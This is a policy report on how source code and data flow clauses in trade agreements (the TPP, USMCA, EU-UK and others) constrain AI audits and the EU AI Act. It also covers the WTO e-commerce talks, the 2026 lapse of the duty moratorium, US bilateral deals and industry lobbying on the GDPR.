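Suppose a government forbids the sale of any high-risk AI system until an auditor has examined its code and weights. A company from another country in the same trade agreement owns one such system, which ranks job applicants.

If a model's weights are not source code, the government can demand them under any of the three clauses. An auditor would then have much of what it needs, because the most thorough technical tests, known as white-box tests, use the model's weights and internal calculations. If weights are source code, the same rules apply to them as to the rest of the code, and whether the government can demand them depends on the agreement.

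*Under the TPP*, the law does what the clause forbids, because it makes access to source code a condition of sale. The government could argue that the program isn't mass-market software. That might work for a system built for one bank, but hardly for a subscription that thousands of employers buy. If the customers include power companies, the government could also point to the exclusion for critical infrastructure. When the text came out, The Volokh Conspiracy's *Cybersecurity and the TPP* predicted "endless disputes" over this exclusion, because nearly all mass-market software ends up on computers that run critical infrastructure.

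If neither argument works, the government needs a general exception. It could argue that the audit enforces its laws against discrimination in hiring. The company's government would reply that the audit is unnecessary, since a tester could submit thousands of invented applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and compare the rankings. The legal answer therefore depends on how much an auditor can learn without seeing inside the system. Jones and colleagues cite research for the claim that such tests are not rigorous enough, but they also say that experts still disagree about how much access a good audit needs. A medical system would be easier to defend than a hiring tool, because health is one of the grounds the exception lists.

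*Under the USMCA*, it makes no difference whether the program is mass-market. It is unclear whether the exception for a "specific" inspection or examination covers an audit that every product must pass. The government could argue that it does, because each audit examines one named product and inspections are often routine. The other side could argue that if every sale could trigger an examination, the ban would forbid almost nothing, so "specific" must mean that the regulator is investigating a particular case. Critics take this second view and conclude that the clause leaves no room for checks before sale. Both readings are plausible. The exception also refers to providing code "to the regulatory body", so a private audit firm would be more likely to qualify if it worked on the regulator's behalf.

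*Under the EU-UK agreement*, the public safety exception probably doesn't help. A job applicant who fills in a web form is a user online, but an unfair rejection is hardly a matter of public safety. An audit before sale looks like a "certification procedure", which Article 207 mentions, but the article only confirms that the general exceptions apply to such procedures. The government would still have to show that it needed the code, much as under the TPP, though it could at least argue that the negotiators had certification in mind.

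The government could reduce its legal risk by asking for documents and outside tests first, and for code only if those proved insufficient. Such a law would be much easier to defend as necessary. But it would slow audits, and auditors would have to explain what the documents and tests left out without having seen the code.

### Newer clauses and proposed repairs

Later agreements deal with audits more directly. The agreement between Britain and Ukraine lets regulators, courts and "designated conformity assessment bodies" obtain code for inspections and examinations, and it omits the troublesome word "specific". The EU's agreement with Singapore goes further and allows access both before and after a product goes on sale, according to Mahusin and Prilliadi. EDRi (2025), a European network of digital rights groups, argues that the bans remain a barrier to software oversight despite these exceptions.

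Jones and colleagues found gaps even in the British text with Ukraine:

- It doesn't define a designated conformity assessment body, so a private audit firm may not count as one.
- Trade unions and consumer groups that want to check a system before anyone uses it have no exception.
- The exception covers court cases, but not arbitration or mediation.
- It doesn't repeat the rights that British copyright law gives to people who study how a program works.

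The brief favours dropping the clause altogether and relying on trade secret law, which existing treaties already require countries to have. Companies would then have to enforce their own rights in foreign courts, which the brief acknowledges is a weakness. Failing that, it proposes a narrow definition of source code that excludes APIs, and a broad exemption for AI rules modelled on the EU's exemption for privacy. The EU's agreement with New Zealand lets each side adopt whatever data protection measures "it deems appropriate". Similar wording for AI would remove most of the argument about whether a measure is necessary. It would also make it easier for a government to demand code for protectionist reasons under the label of AI safety, which is the kind of abuse the clause is supposed to prevent.

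Recent trade agreements differ in how far they restrict access to source code. Article 9.9 of the EU-India agreement, published in February 2026, allows access for investigations, inspections and court cases. In *How India's New Free Trade Agreement with the EU Limits AI Governance*, Kushe (2026) interprets this as allowing access only after something has gone wrong. She contrasts it with India's agreement with Britain, where a footnote expressly mentions "algorithmic accountability", and argues that the EU has kept strong powers under its AI Act while limiting India's.

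That last point is only partly convincing. Clauses like this normally bind both sides, so if the AI Act is compatible with Article 9.9, a similar Indian law should be too. India is at a disadvantage mostly because it hasn't passed one. Kushe's argument is stronger for audits that go further than the EU's, because the clause may make it harder for India to adopt those later.

### How the AI Act draft changed

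The best-documented case of a source code clause affecting an AI law is the EU's AI Act. In early April 2021, the European Commission was finishing its proposal for the Act. The draft gave market surveillance authorities (national agencies that police products on sale) and notified bodies (independent auditors whom governments authorise to certify products) "full" access to the source code of high-risk systems.

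The Commission's trade department objected. The EU-UK agreement was less than four months old, and the department wanted the AI Act to be consistent with it. In an internal note of 9 April, it thanked the digital policy department for having already amended the rules on technical documentation, and then asked for three more changes:

- delete the word "full" for both kinds of inspector;
- say that auditors would get code only to assess whether a high-risk system complied with the act;
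- bind auditors and authorities to confidentiality.

The proposal that the Commission published later that month included all of these changes. The public learned about the note in 2023 from Luca Bertuzzi's article for the news site Euractiv, *How trade commitments narrowed EU rules to access AI's source codes*, which Most Favoured Nation quotes at length.

Parliament and the member states then spent three years on the text. What they did to it matters as much as the note.

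| | Draft before the note | Published proposal, April 2021 | Final act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market surveillance authorities | "Full" access to source code | Access on a reasoned request, where necessary to assess compliance | The same, but only once tests and checks of data and documents have been exhausted or proved insufficient (Article 74(13)) |
| Notified bodies | "Full" access to source code | Access on a reasoned request, where necessary to assess compliance | Access to the trained model and its parameters in place of source code, once other reasonable means have failed (Annex VII) |

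The final Article 74(13) is therefore narrower than anything the trade department is known to have requested. The added condition makes access to source code a last resort, as a cautious trade lawyer would also have done. But lawmakers had other reasons to protect trade secrets, and the note does not explain the condition, which they added later.

The final act replaced notified bodies' access to source code with access to the model's parameters, or weights, which may well be more useful for a modern AI system. It also gives authorities full access to training data and documentation where their work requires it. It doesn't attempt the blanket audit in the example above. For most high-risk systems, the company assesses its own product before sale, without an outside auditor.

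### Two requests for the documents

Kristina Irion, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, obtained the documents behind Euractiv's story through a freedom of information request. A request she made to the trade department in June 2022, *Legal assessment of digital trade/ e-commerce chapters in EU FTAs* (Irion, 2022), is public on the website AsktheEU. She asked for five years of documents linking digital trade to source code, trade secrets, algorithms or AI, and especially for any legal assessment of whether the source code clause was compatible with EU law. The site lists the request as "partially successful".

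Someone else seems to have made the request that reached the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. *The European Commission's refusal to give public access to documents* (2024), the Ombudsman's opening letter in case 318/2024/TM, refers to the complainant as "he" and gives his country as Ireland. He represented a non-governmental organisation, and in April 2023 he asked for everything the trade department had sent or received about the AI Act in the previous two years.

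The Commission missed its deadlines and replied in August 2023, after the complainant first went to the Ombudsman. Of the 14 documents it found, it released three in full and seven with personal data removed, withheld parts of two, and withheld the other two completely. He complained again in February 2024. According to the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's refusal to give full public access*, the Commission argued that releasing the missing passages could weaken its position in trade talks, including those on electronic commerce at the World Trade Organization.

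In September 2024 the Commission released further parts of the four documents, explaining that some of the talks had finished and that the AI Act was now law. The complainant was broadly satisfied. The Ombudsman closed the case as settled on 5 November and found no manifest error in the Commission's decision to withhold the rest.

The secrecy may have been lawful, but it kept the public from using the information while Parliament was still amending the act. The complainant wanted people to know whether the EU put trade negotiations ahead of its own lawmaking, and most of the disputed material came out only after the amendments were finished. The word "full" had already been removed when Parliament first saw the proposal, and nobody outside the Commission knew why. This resembles the power Bachrach and Baratz described to keep matters off the public agenda.

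### Did trade law restrict the right to regulate?

In January 2021, about ten weeks before the trade department wrote its note, Irion told members of the European Parliament and the Commission that the EU's position on source code would limit its ability to regulate AI in consumers' interests. The University of Amsterdam's *New IViR study says EU position on source code endangers AI regulation* (2021) summarises her study, which focused particularly on the World Trade Organization talks. On her reading, officials had decided what access inspectors needed, then accepted less because of a trade commitment.

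Trade policy analyst Sam Lowe accepts the same facts but draws nearly the opposite conclusion in *Why Does The US Hate Digital Trade?*, published in his newsletter, Most Favoured Nation. He says the changes amount to asking for code only when necessary and not publishing it on the internet. He thinks they "actually improved the proposal by making it more focused", and points out that the EU still passed a law that annoys big technology companies. He concedes that the clause had an effect. Governments of open economies used to sign such clauses without much thought because they had no plans to demand code from anyone, but Lowe thinks AI has changed this.

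They disagree about whether "full" access was worth having. An authority with a good reason to see the code can still get it, but it now has to give that reason, and a company that wants to resist can dispute whether the code is necessary. That could matter a lot to a small agency facing a large legal department. On the other hand, an inspector with no reason to read the code could probably spend the time better on other work, and confidentiality rules do the public very little harm.

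Lowe's argument is stronger on this particular edit. The change was modest, and lawmakers who knew nothing of the note later went further in the same direction, so the final act would probably look much the same if the trade department had never written it. But Irion is right about the mechanism, because a treaty commitment did alter a draft AI law before any elected politician had seen it. Article 207 protects only British-owned software on the EU market, yet the Commission narrowed access to all companies' software, including that of American and Chinese companies with no claim under the agreement. If the draft had been more ambitious, the same procedure could have removed something more valuable.

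One case is weak support for stronger claims, such as Jones and colleagues' claim of "mounting evidence" that source code clauses impede AI governance. Most of what they offer is legal analysis of what the clauses might prevent. Their main example of a law that changed is the AI Act. Because they rely on the Euractiv article for that example, and Irion is one of the brief's eight authors, the brief doesn't independently confirm her reading. There could be other cases that nobody has found, since officials rarely announce that they dropped an idea after a warning from the trade ministry.

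### How far the effect goes back to lobbying

The link between the EU-UK agreement and the AI Act draft is well documented, but the evidence connecting them to technology companies is weaker.

The EU seems to have borrowed at least some of the wording. The TPP and the EU-UK agreement use almost identical phrases to forbid governments to require "the transfer of, or access to," the source code of foreign-owned software. The TPP countries had published their text five years earlier, which makes copying likely, directly or through other agreements, but doesn't explain why the EU wanted the clause. European companies also have code they would rather not show foreign governments. On the British side, Jones and colleagues report that industry representatives had regular input on digital trade through an official advisory group, since disbanded, while other groups had nothing similar. That shows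 unequal access, but not that the advisory group asked for Article 207.

There is somewhat better evidence about the original American clause. In February 2015, eight months before the TPP talks ended, the Business Software Alliance (BSA) complained to USTR about actual or planned source code demands in China, Brazil and Nigeria, none of which ever joined the TPP. BSA made the complaint in a submission to USTR's yearly review of other countries' intellectual property rules. Knowledge Ecology International, a campaign group on intellectual property, reprinted it when the TPP text came out. The passages on source code proposed no treaty language. They prove that the industry wanted USTR to act against such demands, and the clause was one way of doing so, but they don't prove that the industry drafted it.

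Software companies also lobbied on the AI Act. In a position paper, BSA objected that access to source code could "jeopardize key trade secrets", but authorities kept their access in the end. The paper came well after the trade department's note, so it can't have caused the 2021 changes.

Very little of the narrowing can be confidently traced to lobbying, and the case falls short of Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture. The released note shows officials applying a treaty, which was their job. Nothing in its reported contents suggests that a company asked them to, and the public probably lost little. The case adds to Wendy Li's account of Washington by showing that an industry may not need to lobby each time. Once a clause is in force, trade officials will check new laws against it on their own initiative, including laws on technology that the negotiators never considered.

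## How durable were the industry's gains in trade?

In late October 2023 the United States withdrew support for its own proposals on data flows, data storage and source code at the World Trade Organization (WTO), where about 90 members were negotiating an agreement on electronic commerce. Companies had worked for roughly a decade to get these clauses into American trade policy, and the government dropped them from its WTO position with one statement from US Trade Representative Katherine Tai's office. The statement did not affect agreements already in force. Under the USMCA, the United States, Canada and Mexico still could not make companies store data locally.

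Since 2023, government support for the treaty clauses the industry won has changed several times, but the clauses themselves have changed much less.

### The 2023 reversal

USTR (2023) explained that many countries were rethinking their approach to data and source code, and that it wanted to leave "enough policy space for those debates to unfold". Earlier that month, the United States had also paused similar proposals in the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework talks, according to the law firm Wiley's *USTR Reverses Course on WTO Digital Trade Talks* (2023).

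Senator Warren, whose office had published the lobbying emails earlier that year, was the best-known critic of the old approach. She and other Democrats in Congress, along with unions and consumer groups, argued that a trade agreement could rule out some of the options for laws on privacy, competition and AI while Congress was still debating them.

Objections came quickly from both Congress and industry. Ron Wyden, the Democrat who chaired the Senate committee responsible for trade, called the decision a "win for China". The US Chamber of Commerce, the National Foreign Trade Council and the Coalition of Services Industries accused USTR of giving up American leadership on digital rules.

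This episode counts against the idea that the industry had captured USTR. If officials could no longer see digital trade from any point of view but the industry's, they should not have been able to drop its main demands over the protests of its lobby groups. But the episode doesn't refute Wendy Li's account, which is mostly about career staff. It shows only that political appointees can overrule an office's habits once enough politicians take an interest. USTR said that the debate wasn't over and never called the clauses bad, which left a later government free to take them up again.

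### What the WTO text left out

The remaining negotiators finished a text in July 2024. It includes only one of the five standard clauses in digital trade chapters, the promise not to charge customs duties. It omits the clauses on data flows, data storage, source code and equal treatment of digital products. The rest covers less disputed matters, such as consumer protection, electronic payments and personal data protection.

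China's presence in the talks probably also contributed to the gaps, since it was never likely to accept a strong promise on data flows. But the American withdrawal made the proposal easier to drop, because the United States had been its main sponsor. The United States then declined to join the agreement anyway, partly because it wanted a broader national security exception.

The agreement also lacked a legal basis in the WTO. A group of members can add its own agreement to the WTO's rules only if all 166 members consent. The participants sought that consent in February 2025 and again that December, and failed both times, as they acknowledge in a declaration published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. On 28 March 2026, at the WTO's ministerial meeting in Yaoundé, Cameroon, they adopted interim arrangements under which 66 members will apply the agreement among themselves while they keep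 trying to bring it into the WTO. These members account for about 70 percent of world trade, according to a press release issued jointly by Australia's foreign ministry, Japan and Singapore (DFAT, 2026). Junio (2026) notes in *MC14 in Yaoundé* that the agreement takes effect once 45 members have ratified it.

This is a modest gain for the technology companies. Electronic signatures that work abroad help online shops, but they help everyone else too, and governments that join can still require data to be stored locally unless another treaty forbids it.

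### How the duty ban lapsed

The ban on customs duties was older than the industry's campaign. In May 1998 WTO members agreed to "continue their current practice of not imposing customs duties on electronic transmissions". Few products crossed borders electronically then, so members gave up almost nothing. The ban was also legally weak. Jose (2026) explains in *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* that it stood outside the agreements covered by the WTO's dispute system, so no member could bring a case over a breach. No member ever charged such duties, but Jose thinks the difficulty of collecting them probably deterred governments more than the promise did.

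The ban also needed regular renewal by consensus. It lapsed in 1999 and 2003, when ministerial meetings collapsed over other subjects, and members later restored it. Disagreement over the ban grew as films, music and software moved online, because some developing countries feared losing tariff revenue and room for their own digital industries. In 2022 India, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Sri Lanka threatened to block renewal. Members extended the ban but attached an expiry date, which they changed in 2024 to the next ministerial meeting or 31 March 2026, whichever came first.

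In Yaoundé the United States first asked for a permanent ban, then reduced its request to an extension until the end of 2030. According to USTR's *Press Release Regarding the WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026), 164 members accepted the extension. Brazil and Turkey refused. The meeting ended early on 30 March, and the ban lapsed.

USTR blames the two countries that said no, but they wanted to renew the ban for two years, as members usually had. India and South Africa had stopped insisting that it expire. So the final dispute was over whether to renew it for two years or nearly five, and the United States, which wanted more certainty for business, would not accept two. Brazil's government doesn't seem to oppose digital trade rules in general. Macia (2026) reports in *Lula promulga acordo digital com o Mercosul após barrar proposta dos EUA* that in August the government put a digital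 agreement with its neighbours in the Mercosur bloc into force at home.

The American offer stayed open until the May meeting of the WTO's General Council, which runs the organisation between ministerial meetings. Turkey announced there that it would no longer block a temporary extension, but Brazil still refused to accept one, and the offer expired. In a statement to the meeting, the American ambassador concluded that any future WTO negotiations would be among willing groups of members (Barloon 2026, *WTO General Council Meeting*).

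### Two overlapping groups

The United States had such a group ready. From 8 May 2026 its members promised not to charge customs duties on one another's electronic transmissions, including their content, such as films. The group started with 19 members and had 25 by September, counting the European Union as one. Kanth (2026) lists them in *WTO*, an article for the Third World Network, which is hostile to the pact, and notes that Canada is missing. Canada's absence makes little difference to its trade with the United States, because the USMCA already forbids such duties.

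The promise covers much of the trade that American companies care about, but it is a statement of intent among friendly governments. The head of the International Chamber of Commerce called it a temporary fix, according to Digital Watch's *WTO members form duty-free pact after e-commerce moratorium lapses*. India and Brazil, which are among the large markets where a duty would hurt most, have not joined this group or the e-commerce agreement.

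The two groups share many members, but the United States belongs only to its own and has attacked the other's legal standing. Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) reports that in July the United States told the General Council that the e-commerce agreement was not a WTO agreement. Pakistan was also critical. It said it had no problem with the contents, but it objected that the participants were using the WTO's staff and director-general for a deal that the membership had not approved.

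The argument continued when the General Council met on 5 and 6 October. The United States criticised the director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, for agreeing to act as depositary, the official who receives countries' ratifications. The European Union defended her. The blog's report on the meeting, *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is 'overloaded'* (2026), states that the e-commerce agreement has 67 participants and is still blocked from the WTO's rules. Members took no decision on the duty ban, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*, so it remained lapsed.

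### Ten agreements, mostly one-way

By then the United States had moved most of its effort out of Geneva. This was forum shifting, which means moving a dispute over rules to a venue where one side expects a better result. Brazil could block the United States in talks among 166 governments, but most partners gave way in bilateral talks under the threat of tariffs.

The results are called Agreements on Reciprocal Trade. *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions in Recent Agreements* (2026), from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), lists ten concluded by 18 August 2026, with Argentina, Bangladesh, Cambodia, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Indonesia, Jordan, Malaysia and Taiwan. CCIA is the lobby group that the USTR official Jonathan McHale joined in 2022. In November Donald Trump and Thailand's prime minister announced another agreement in the White House's *Joint Statement on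 an Agreement Between the United States of America* (2026).

| What the partner promises | How many of the ten | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Not to discriminate against American digital products | 10 | Bangladesh's promise leaves out digital services |
| Not to make American companies hand over source code or other technology as a condition of doing business | 10 | Regulators and courts may still demand code for a specific investigation or inspection |
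| Not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions | 10 | Indonesia must also delete its tariff lines for "intangible products" |
| Not to disadvantage American service companies | 8 | El Salvador and Guatemala made no such promise |
| Not to adopt digital competition rules that unreasonably restrict American commerce | 1 | Cambodia |
| To stop requiring companies to disclose encryption keys | 1 | Bangladesh |

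Indonesia's promise shows what bilateral talks could achieve. Indonesia was the only WTO member to have created tariff lines for certain digital products, and it had long argued that the duty ban covered only the transmission, not the content. Two decades of discussion in Geneva had not settled that question, but the bilateral text settles it for Indonesia, which must also stop asking importers for customs declarations on electronic transmissions.

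Most of the promises are one-sided. Cambodia may not require an American company's source code, but the United States makes no matching promise about Cambodian software. Warren and her allies could say that the clauses in the TPP and the USMCA limited Congress, because those agreements bound both sides. That objection does not apply to the new source code promises, which restrict only the other country's parliament.

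They are also broader than the older source code clauses. The ban covers any "particular technology, production process, source code, or other proprietary knowledge". That very likely includes the weights of an AI model, which the USMCA's wording may or may not cover. But the exception for inspectors mentions only source code and algorithms expressed in it. A company could therefore argue that the ban protects its weights and that the exception doesn't apply to them.

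CCIA clearly likes these results and suggests that they could serve as a template for later negotiations, but its mapping doesn't show that the industry wrote them. The mapping also shows that the United States got less on competition rules aimed at large platforms, which CCIA treats as a major barrier to trade. Only Cambodia promised anything on them. The Korean deal also mentions platform rules, but CCIA classes it as a non-binding political commitment.

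### What enforces the promises

None of the enforcement articles that CCIA reproduces sends disputes to an arbitration panel. A government that thinks its partner has broken a promise should ask for consultations "when practicable", and may then act under its own law. Most of the agreements also state that they don't stop either side from imposing tariffs for reasons such as unfair trade or national security. The agreement with Bangladesh is the most direct, allowing the United States to bring back the tariff rate that Trump announced for the country on 2 April 2025 if consultations fail.

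Fear of American tariffs is the main thing holding the partners to their promises. That fear became less immediate in February 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency powers law Trump had used for the April 2025 tariffs does not allow a president to impose tariffs at all. The Bangladeshi agreement still refers to the old rate, but the United States would need a different law to charge it. The ruling also removed part of what the partners had received in return, because they had made their promises to get lower rates under a tariff scheme that turned out to be unlawful.

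The administration replaced those tariffs with temporary ones, which another law limits to 150 days, and turned to Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows duties on a country's goods if an investigation finds that the country treats American commerce unfairly. These investigations take months and require evidence, so they are slower than an emergency order, but they are still a real threat. Brazil faces additional duties after two of them, and in November it asked for a panel to review those duties, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). Other partners still seem to think it wise to honor their deals. European governments gave final approval to their tariff deal with Trump in June, four months after the ruling and just before his 4 July deadline, according to The Straits Times' *EU-US trade deal to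 take effect before Trump deadline* (2026).

It is less clear how many of the ten agreements are in force. An agreement binds neither side until both have finished their domestic procedures and notified each other, and some then have a waiting period of up to 90 days. Guatemala's was still not in force on 1 July 2026, when it was waiting for the temporary American tariffs to end (Lopez, 2026, *Guatemala's US Trade Deal Hangs on a July Tariff Deadline*). The economist Richard Baldwin, who is sceptical about Trump's trade deals as a group, cites a review that found several were never finished and others never materialised after the announcement (Baldwin, 2026, *Before You Read the China Deal, Check the 2025 Trumpian Trade Deals*). The ten agreements have published texts, so they are well past the announcement stage. But CCIA's figure counts what governments have agreed to, and the number of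 countries that are actually bound may be much smaller.

### The USMCA loses its extension

The USMCA is the industry's most valuable agreement, because it binds the United States' two largest neighbours and its data storage rules have the fewest exceptions. Under its sunset clause, it expires in 2036 unless it is extended. The first review was due on 1 July 2026, and the United States refused to extend the agreement.

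Technology groups had asked USTR to extend the USMCA, keep its digital chapter, and use the review to challenge two Canadian laws. One makes streaming services contribute to Canadian programmes, and the other makes large platforms pay for news. Canada can argue that the agreement's exemption for cultural industries covers both laws, so the digital chapter alone was unlikely to remove them.

These two requests conflicted. An extension was the main thing Washington could withhold from Canada, so pressing Canada over streaming and news put the extension at risk. In December 2025 the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, had told Congress that both laws were among the problems Canada needed to fix, along with others such as access for American dairy products. The administration used the industry's complaints in a way that made the industry's best treaty less secure. Those complaints were not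 the only cause, since the administration had larger ones about goods.

The digital chapter stays in force for now despite the refusal, and the three countries will review the agreement every year until they extend it or it expires. The reviews could improve the text for the industry, for instance through the possible side letter on model weights. But each review gives all three governments another chance to ask for something in exchange, and any of them can leave on six months' notice.

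### Treaty text and the government of the day

| Gain | What it rests on | What could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Data and source code clauses in the CPTPP and Singapore's agreements | Treaties to which the United States does not belong | Members leaving, or agreeing on a new text |
| The same clauses in the USMCA | A treaty that runs to 2036 | Six months' notice from one country, or no extension |
| The WTO's duty ban | Regular renewal by every member | One member's refusal, as in March 2026 |
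| Promises in the Agreements on Reciprocal Trade | Agreed texts and the threat of tariffs | A partner that never ratifies, or a threat that partners stop believing |
| American support for the clauses in new talks | The policy of the current administration | A statement, as in October 2023 |

American politics has the least influence over clauses in agreements that the United States has left or never joined. Tai could not withdraw Singapore's promises to Chile and New Zealand, and Trump cannot offer them in negotiations. This is a strange result for a campaign centred on Washington, and it depended on other governments finding the text useful for their own purposes.

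A rule's legal form protected it better than wide support did. Nearly every WTO member was willing to renew the duty ban for some period, but it lapsed because renewal required unanimity. The USMCA's data clauses have far more opponents in the United States than the duty ban had at the WTO, but removing them requires reopening or leaving the whole agreement.

Treaty clauses also depend on the government of the day, because companies rely on their governments to bring cases. A trade representative who dislikes a clause can leave it unenforced without changing the text. This matters less than it might, because clauses also have an effect without a dispute, as one did on the draft AI Act.

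The critics' victory of 2023 was as vulnerable to elections as the industry's earlier ones. The critics had persuaded one administration, and by the autumn of 2025 the next one was asking for source code promises again. Tai's decision did have one lasting effect. The WTO text came out without the clauses, and its participants have not reopened it.

Three years is a short time in which to judge whether these gains will last. No government appears to have left a trade agreement because of its data or source code clauses, so the evidence that treaty text lasts comes mostly from a time when nobody was trying hard to remove it. The annual USMCA reviews may provide a better test, particularly if a future American administration shares Tai's doubts and can offer to extend the agreement in exchange for a weaker digital chapter.

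## What happened when companies lobbied on privacy rules?

A data flow clause helps a company most when a privacy law would otherwise keep personal data inside a country. The best-known such law is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the Commission proposed in January 2012 and which took effect in May 2018. It covers companies anywhere that sell to people in the EU or track their behaviour. Companies lobbied hard to soften it. They also depended on special deals that let data cross the Atlantic, and some supported a voluntary certificate as an alternative to strict law. In Europe they did best with national ministers, who negotiate in private, and worst with the judges of the EU's top court.

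### Copied amendments

The Commission drafts EU laws. The elected Parliament and the Council, made up of national ministers, then amend the draft and have to agree on a final text. Hildén's doctoral thesis, *The Politics of Datafication* (2019), compares each version of the GDPR with the lobbyists' position papers. It found that businesses dominated the Commission's public consultations, but the Commission's draft was closer to what privacy groups wanted. One reason, according to the University of Helsinki's summary of the thesis, *Doctoral dissertation*, is that the Commission's justice department cared more about citizens' rights.

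The lobbyists had more success in Parliament. Its members proposed 3,998 amendments. *What drives the European Parliament?* (Moulonguet, 2016) reports an official's estimate that about 90 percent of them came from industry. Jan Philipp Albrecht, the Green member in charge of the legislation, agreed with that estimate.

In early 2013 a group of activists, including the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems, started LobbyPlag, a website that compared the amendments with leaked lobby papers. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Crowdsourced lobby exposé shows Internet giants have footprints on our data privacy* (2013) reports that members had copied dozens of amendments word for word. The sources included Amazon, eBay, the American Chamber of Commerce and the European Banking Federation, according to Privacy International's *Amazon and eBay lobbyists found to be writing EU data protection law*.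 Open Rights Group's *LobbyPlag brief* (2020) reports that about a quarter of the amendments from Malcolm Harbour, a British member, contained lobby text, and that the shares for two of his British colleagues were nearly as high. Harbour told The Independent that he had "consulted extensively". Marco Maas, who set up the website, recalled that when he asked a German member where the wording of one harmful change had come from, the member did not know.

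One example is the definition of "pseudonymous data", in which a code replaces a person's name. Five members in at least two committees proposed a definition identical to one from the American Chamber of Commerce. Defining this kind of data separately allowed lawmakers to set lighter rules for it. Hildén points out that Google's advertising ID is such a code, and that an advertiser may learn more about a phone's owner from it than from a social security number.

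Privacy groups' allies copied from them just as readily. Green and Pirate members copied extensively from European Digital Rights and the Dutch group Bits of Freedom. Most members copied from groups they already agreed with, as Hall and Deardorff's model of lobbying as help to allies predicts. But companies and privacy groups did not have equal resources. And a member who could not remember where an amendment came from was probably not using the lobbyist's help to pursue his own goals.

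The LobbyPlag activists also rated more than 3,100 amendments from the lead committee, which deals with civil liberties. They judged that 1,263 would weaken privacy, 943 would strengthen it and 953 would do neither. Because campaigners made these judgments, the exact numbers deserve some caution. More importantly, most amendments fail, so these counts don't show what Parliament adopted. Hildén ran plagiarism software on the changes that Parliament finally adopted and found few long passages from the leaked papers. The software could not detect deletions, though, and Parliament made at least one that mattered. It removed a rule that made consent invalid where one side had much more power than the other, as an employer has over an employee. The American Chamber of Commerce and two financial lobby groups had asked for this deletion.

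### What the companies won and lost

The final law was closer to the Council's version than to Parliament's. Hildén concludes that business interests prevailed "in many instances", but the results on six disputed points are mixed.

| Issue | What many companies wanted | What the GDPR requires |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | "Unambiguous" consent for ordinary data, not the "explicit" consent in the Commission's draft | Unambiguous consent, and explicit consent only for sensitive data and a few other uses |
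| Data leaks | Duties that depend on the level of risk | Companies must warn the people affected only if the risk to them is high |
| Complaints by campaign groups | No collective legal action | Groups may act for people who ask them to, and without being asked only where national law allows it |
| Pseudonymous data | A separate category with lighter rules | It remains personal data, although using a code counts as a safeguard |
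| Amount of data | No strict duty to collect the minimum | Companies may collect only what their purpose requires |
| Fines | No heavy fines | Up to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher |

The companies did well on the first three and badly on the others. The fines were probably their biggest loss. Parliament had wanted a maximum fine of 5 percent of turnover and the Commission 2 percent, and the compromise was 4 percent. A company with a turnover of €50 billion now risks a fine of €2 billion, while Britain's maximum under the old rules was £500,000.

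Ministers restored the word "unambiguous" after advertisers had argued for it. Hildén says that many of the Council's amendments looked "as if lifted directly from the proposals of IT lobbyists". But the word was already in the EU's 1995 privacy law, so some ministers may have preferred the rule they knew. Bits of Freedom used freedom of information requests to obtain lobbying letters sent to the Dutch government, and found clear similarities with the government's position. It could not show that the letters had shaped that position, because officials might have made up their minds earlier. The Council deliberates in private, so it is hard to tell whether lobbying changed any government's position.

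Lobbying made the new law weaker than the Commission's draft on several points. If that was capture, it was what Moss and Carpenter call weak capture, because the new law still protected Europeans better than the 1995 law had.

### How much did Snowden change?

Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance began in June 2013, while Parliament was working through the amendments, and they embarrassed the technology industry's allies there. Albrecht and the privacy groups argued that members who listened to the big American companies were helping the National Security Agency spy on Europeans.

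Hildén thinks the Snowden leaks changed Parliament's position. Before June 2013 its members were very open to business lobbying, and afterwards they passed a text that mostly strengthened people's control over their data. Moulonguet, who interviewed nine people involved, thinks the effect was smaller. Six of them brought up Snowden without being asked, but they could name only one part of the text that changed as a result, a section on sending data abroad that included limits on foreign authorities' demands for it. The text was already well advanced when the story broke, and Moulonguet thinks Snowden mainly made it easier to pass. The committee approved it by 51 votes to 1, and the full Parliament by 621 to 10.

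Both could be right, because it's impossible to tell from an adopted text which harmful amendments would have passed without Snowden's revelations. Before June 2013, both Albrecht and the EU's justice commissioner had feared that Parliament was watering the draft down, so Snowden's main effect may have been to stop harmful amendments from passing. Moulonguet gives more credit to Albrecht and the civil liberties committee. One parliamentary assistant said, admitting some exaggeration, that under another committee "we would have ended up with very little rules on protection".

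The disclosures had much less effect in the Council. Ministers did not have to defend individual amendments in public, so they had less reason to worry about appearing friendly to the industry.

### The court and the transatlantic deals

EU law generally forbids companies from sending personal data to countries that don't protect it well enough. The European Commission can lift this restriction by formally deciding that a country's protection is "adequate". It has done so three times for companies in the United States that promise to follow a set of privacy principles.

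| Deal | Approved | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harbor | 2000 | The EU's Court of Justice annulled it in 2015 |
| Privacy Shield | 2016 | The court annulled it in 2020 |
| Data Privacy Framework | 2023 | A lower EU court upheld it in 2025, and an appeal is pending |

Schrems brought down the first two. In 2013 he complained to the Irish data protection authority that Facebook's Irish subsidiary was sending his data to the United States, where intelligence agencies could access it, as Snowden had just revealed. The case reached the Court of Justice, which required American protection to be "essentially equivalent" to Europe's. It was not, because American authorities could have general access to the content of people's communications, and Europeans had no legal way to see the data or have it deleted.

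Privacy Shield added an ombudsperson in the US State Department to handle Europeans' complaints. The court found that this official was not independent enough and could not give the intelligence agencies binding orders. It also found that the surveillance programmes went beyond what was strictly necessary. Both judgments were therefore based on surveillance and redress (WilmerHale, *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework*, 2025). The companies' own privacy promises were not the main problem, and Facebook could not have changed American intelligence law by lobbying in Brussels.

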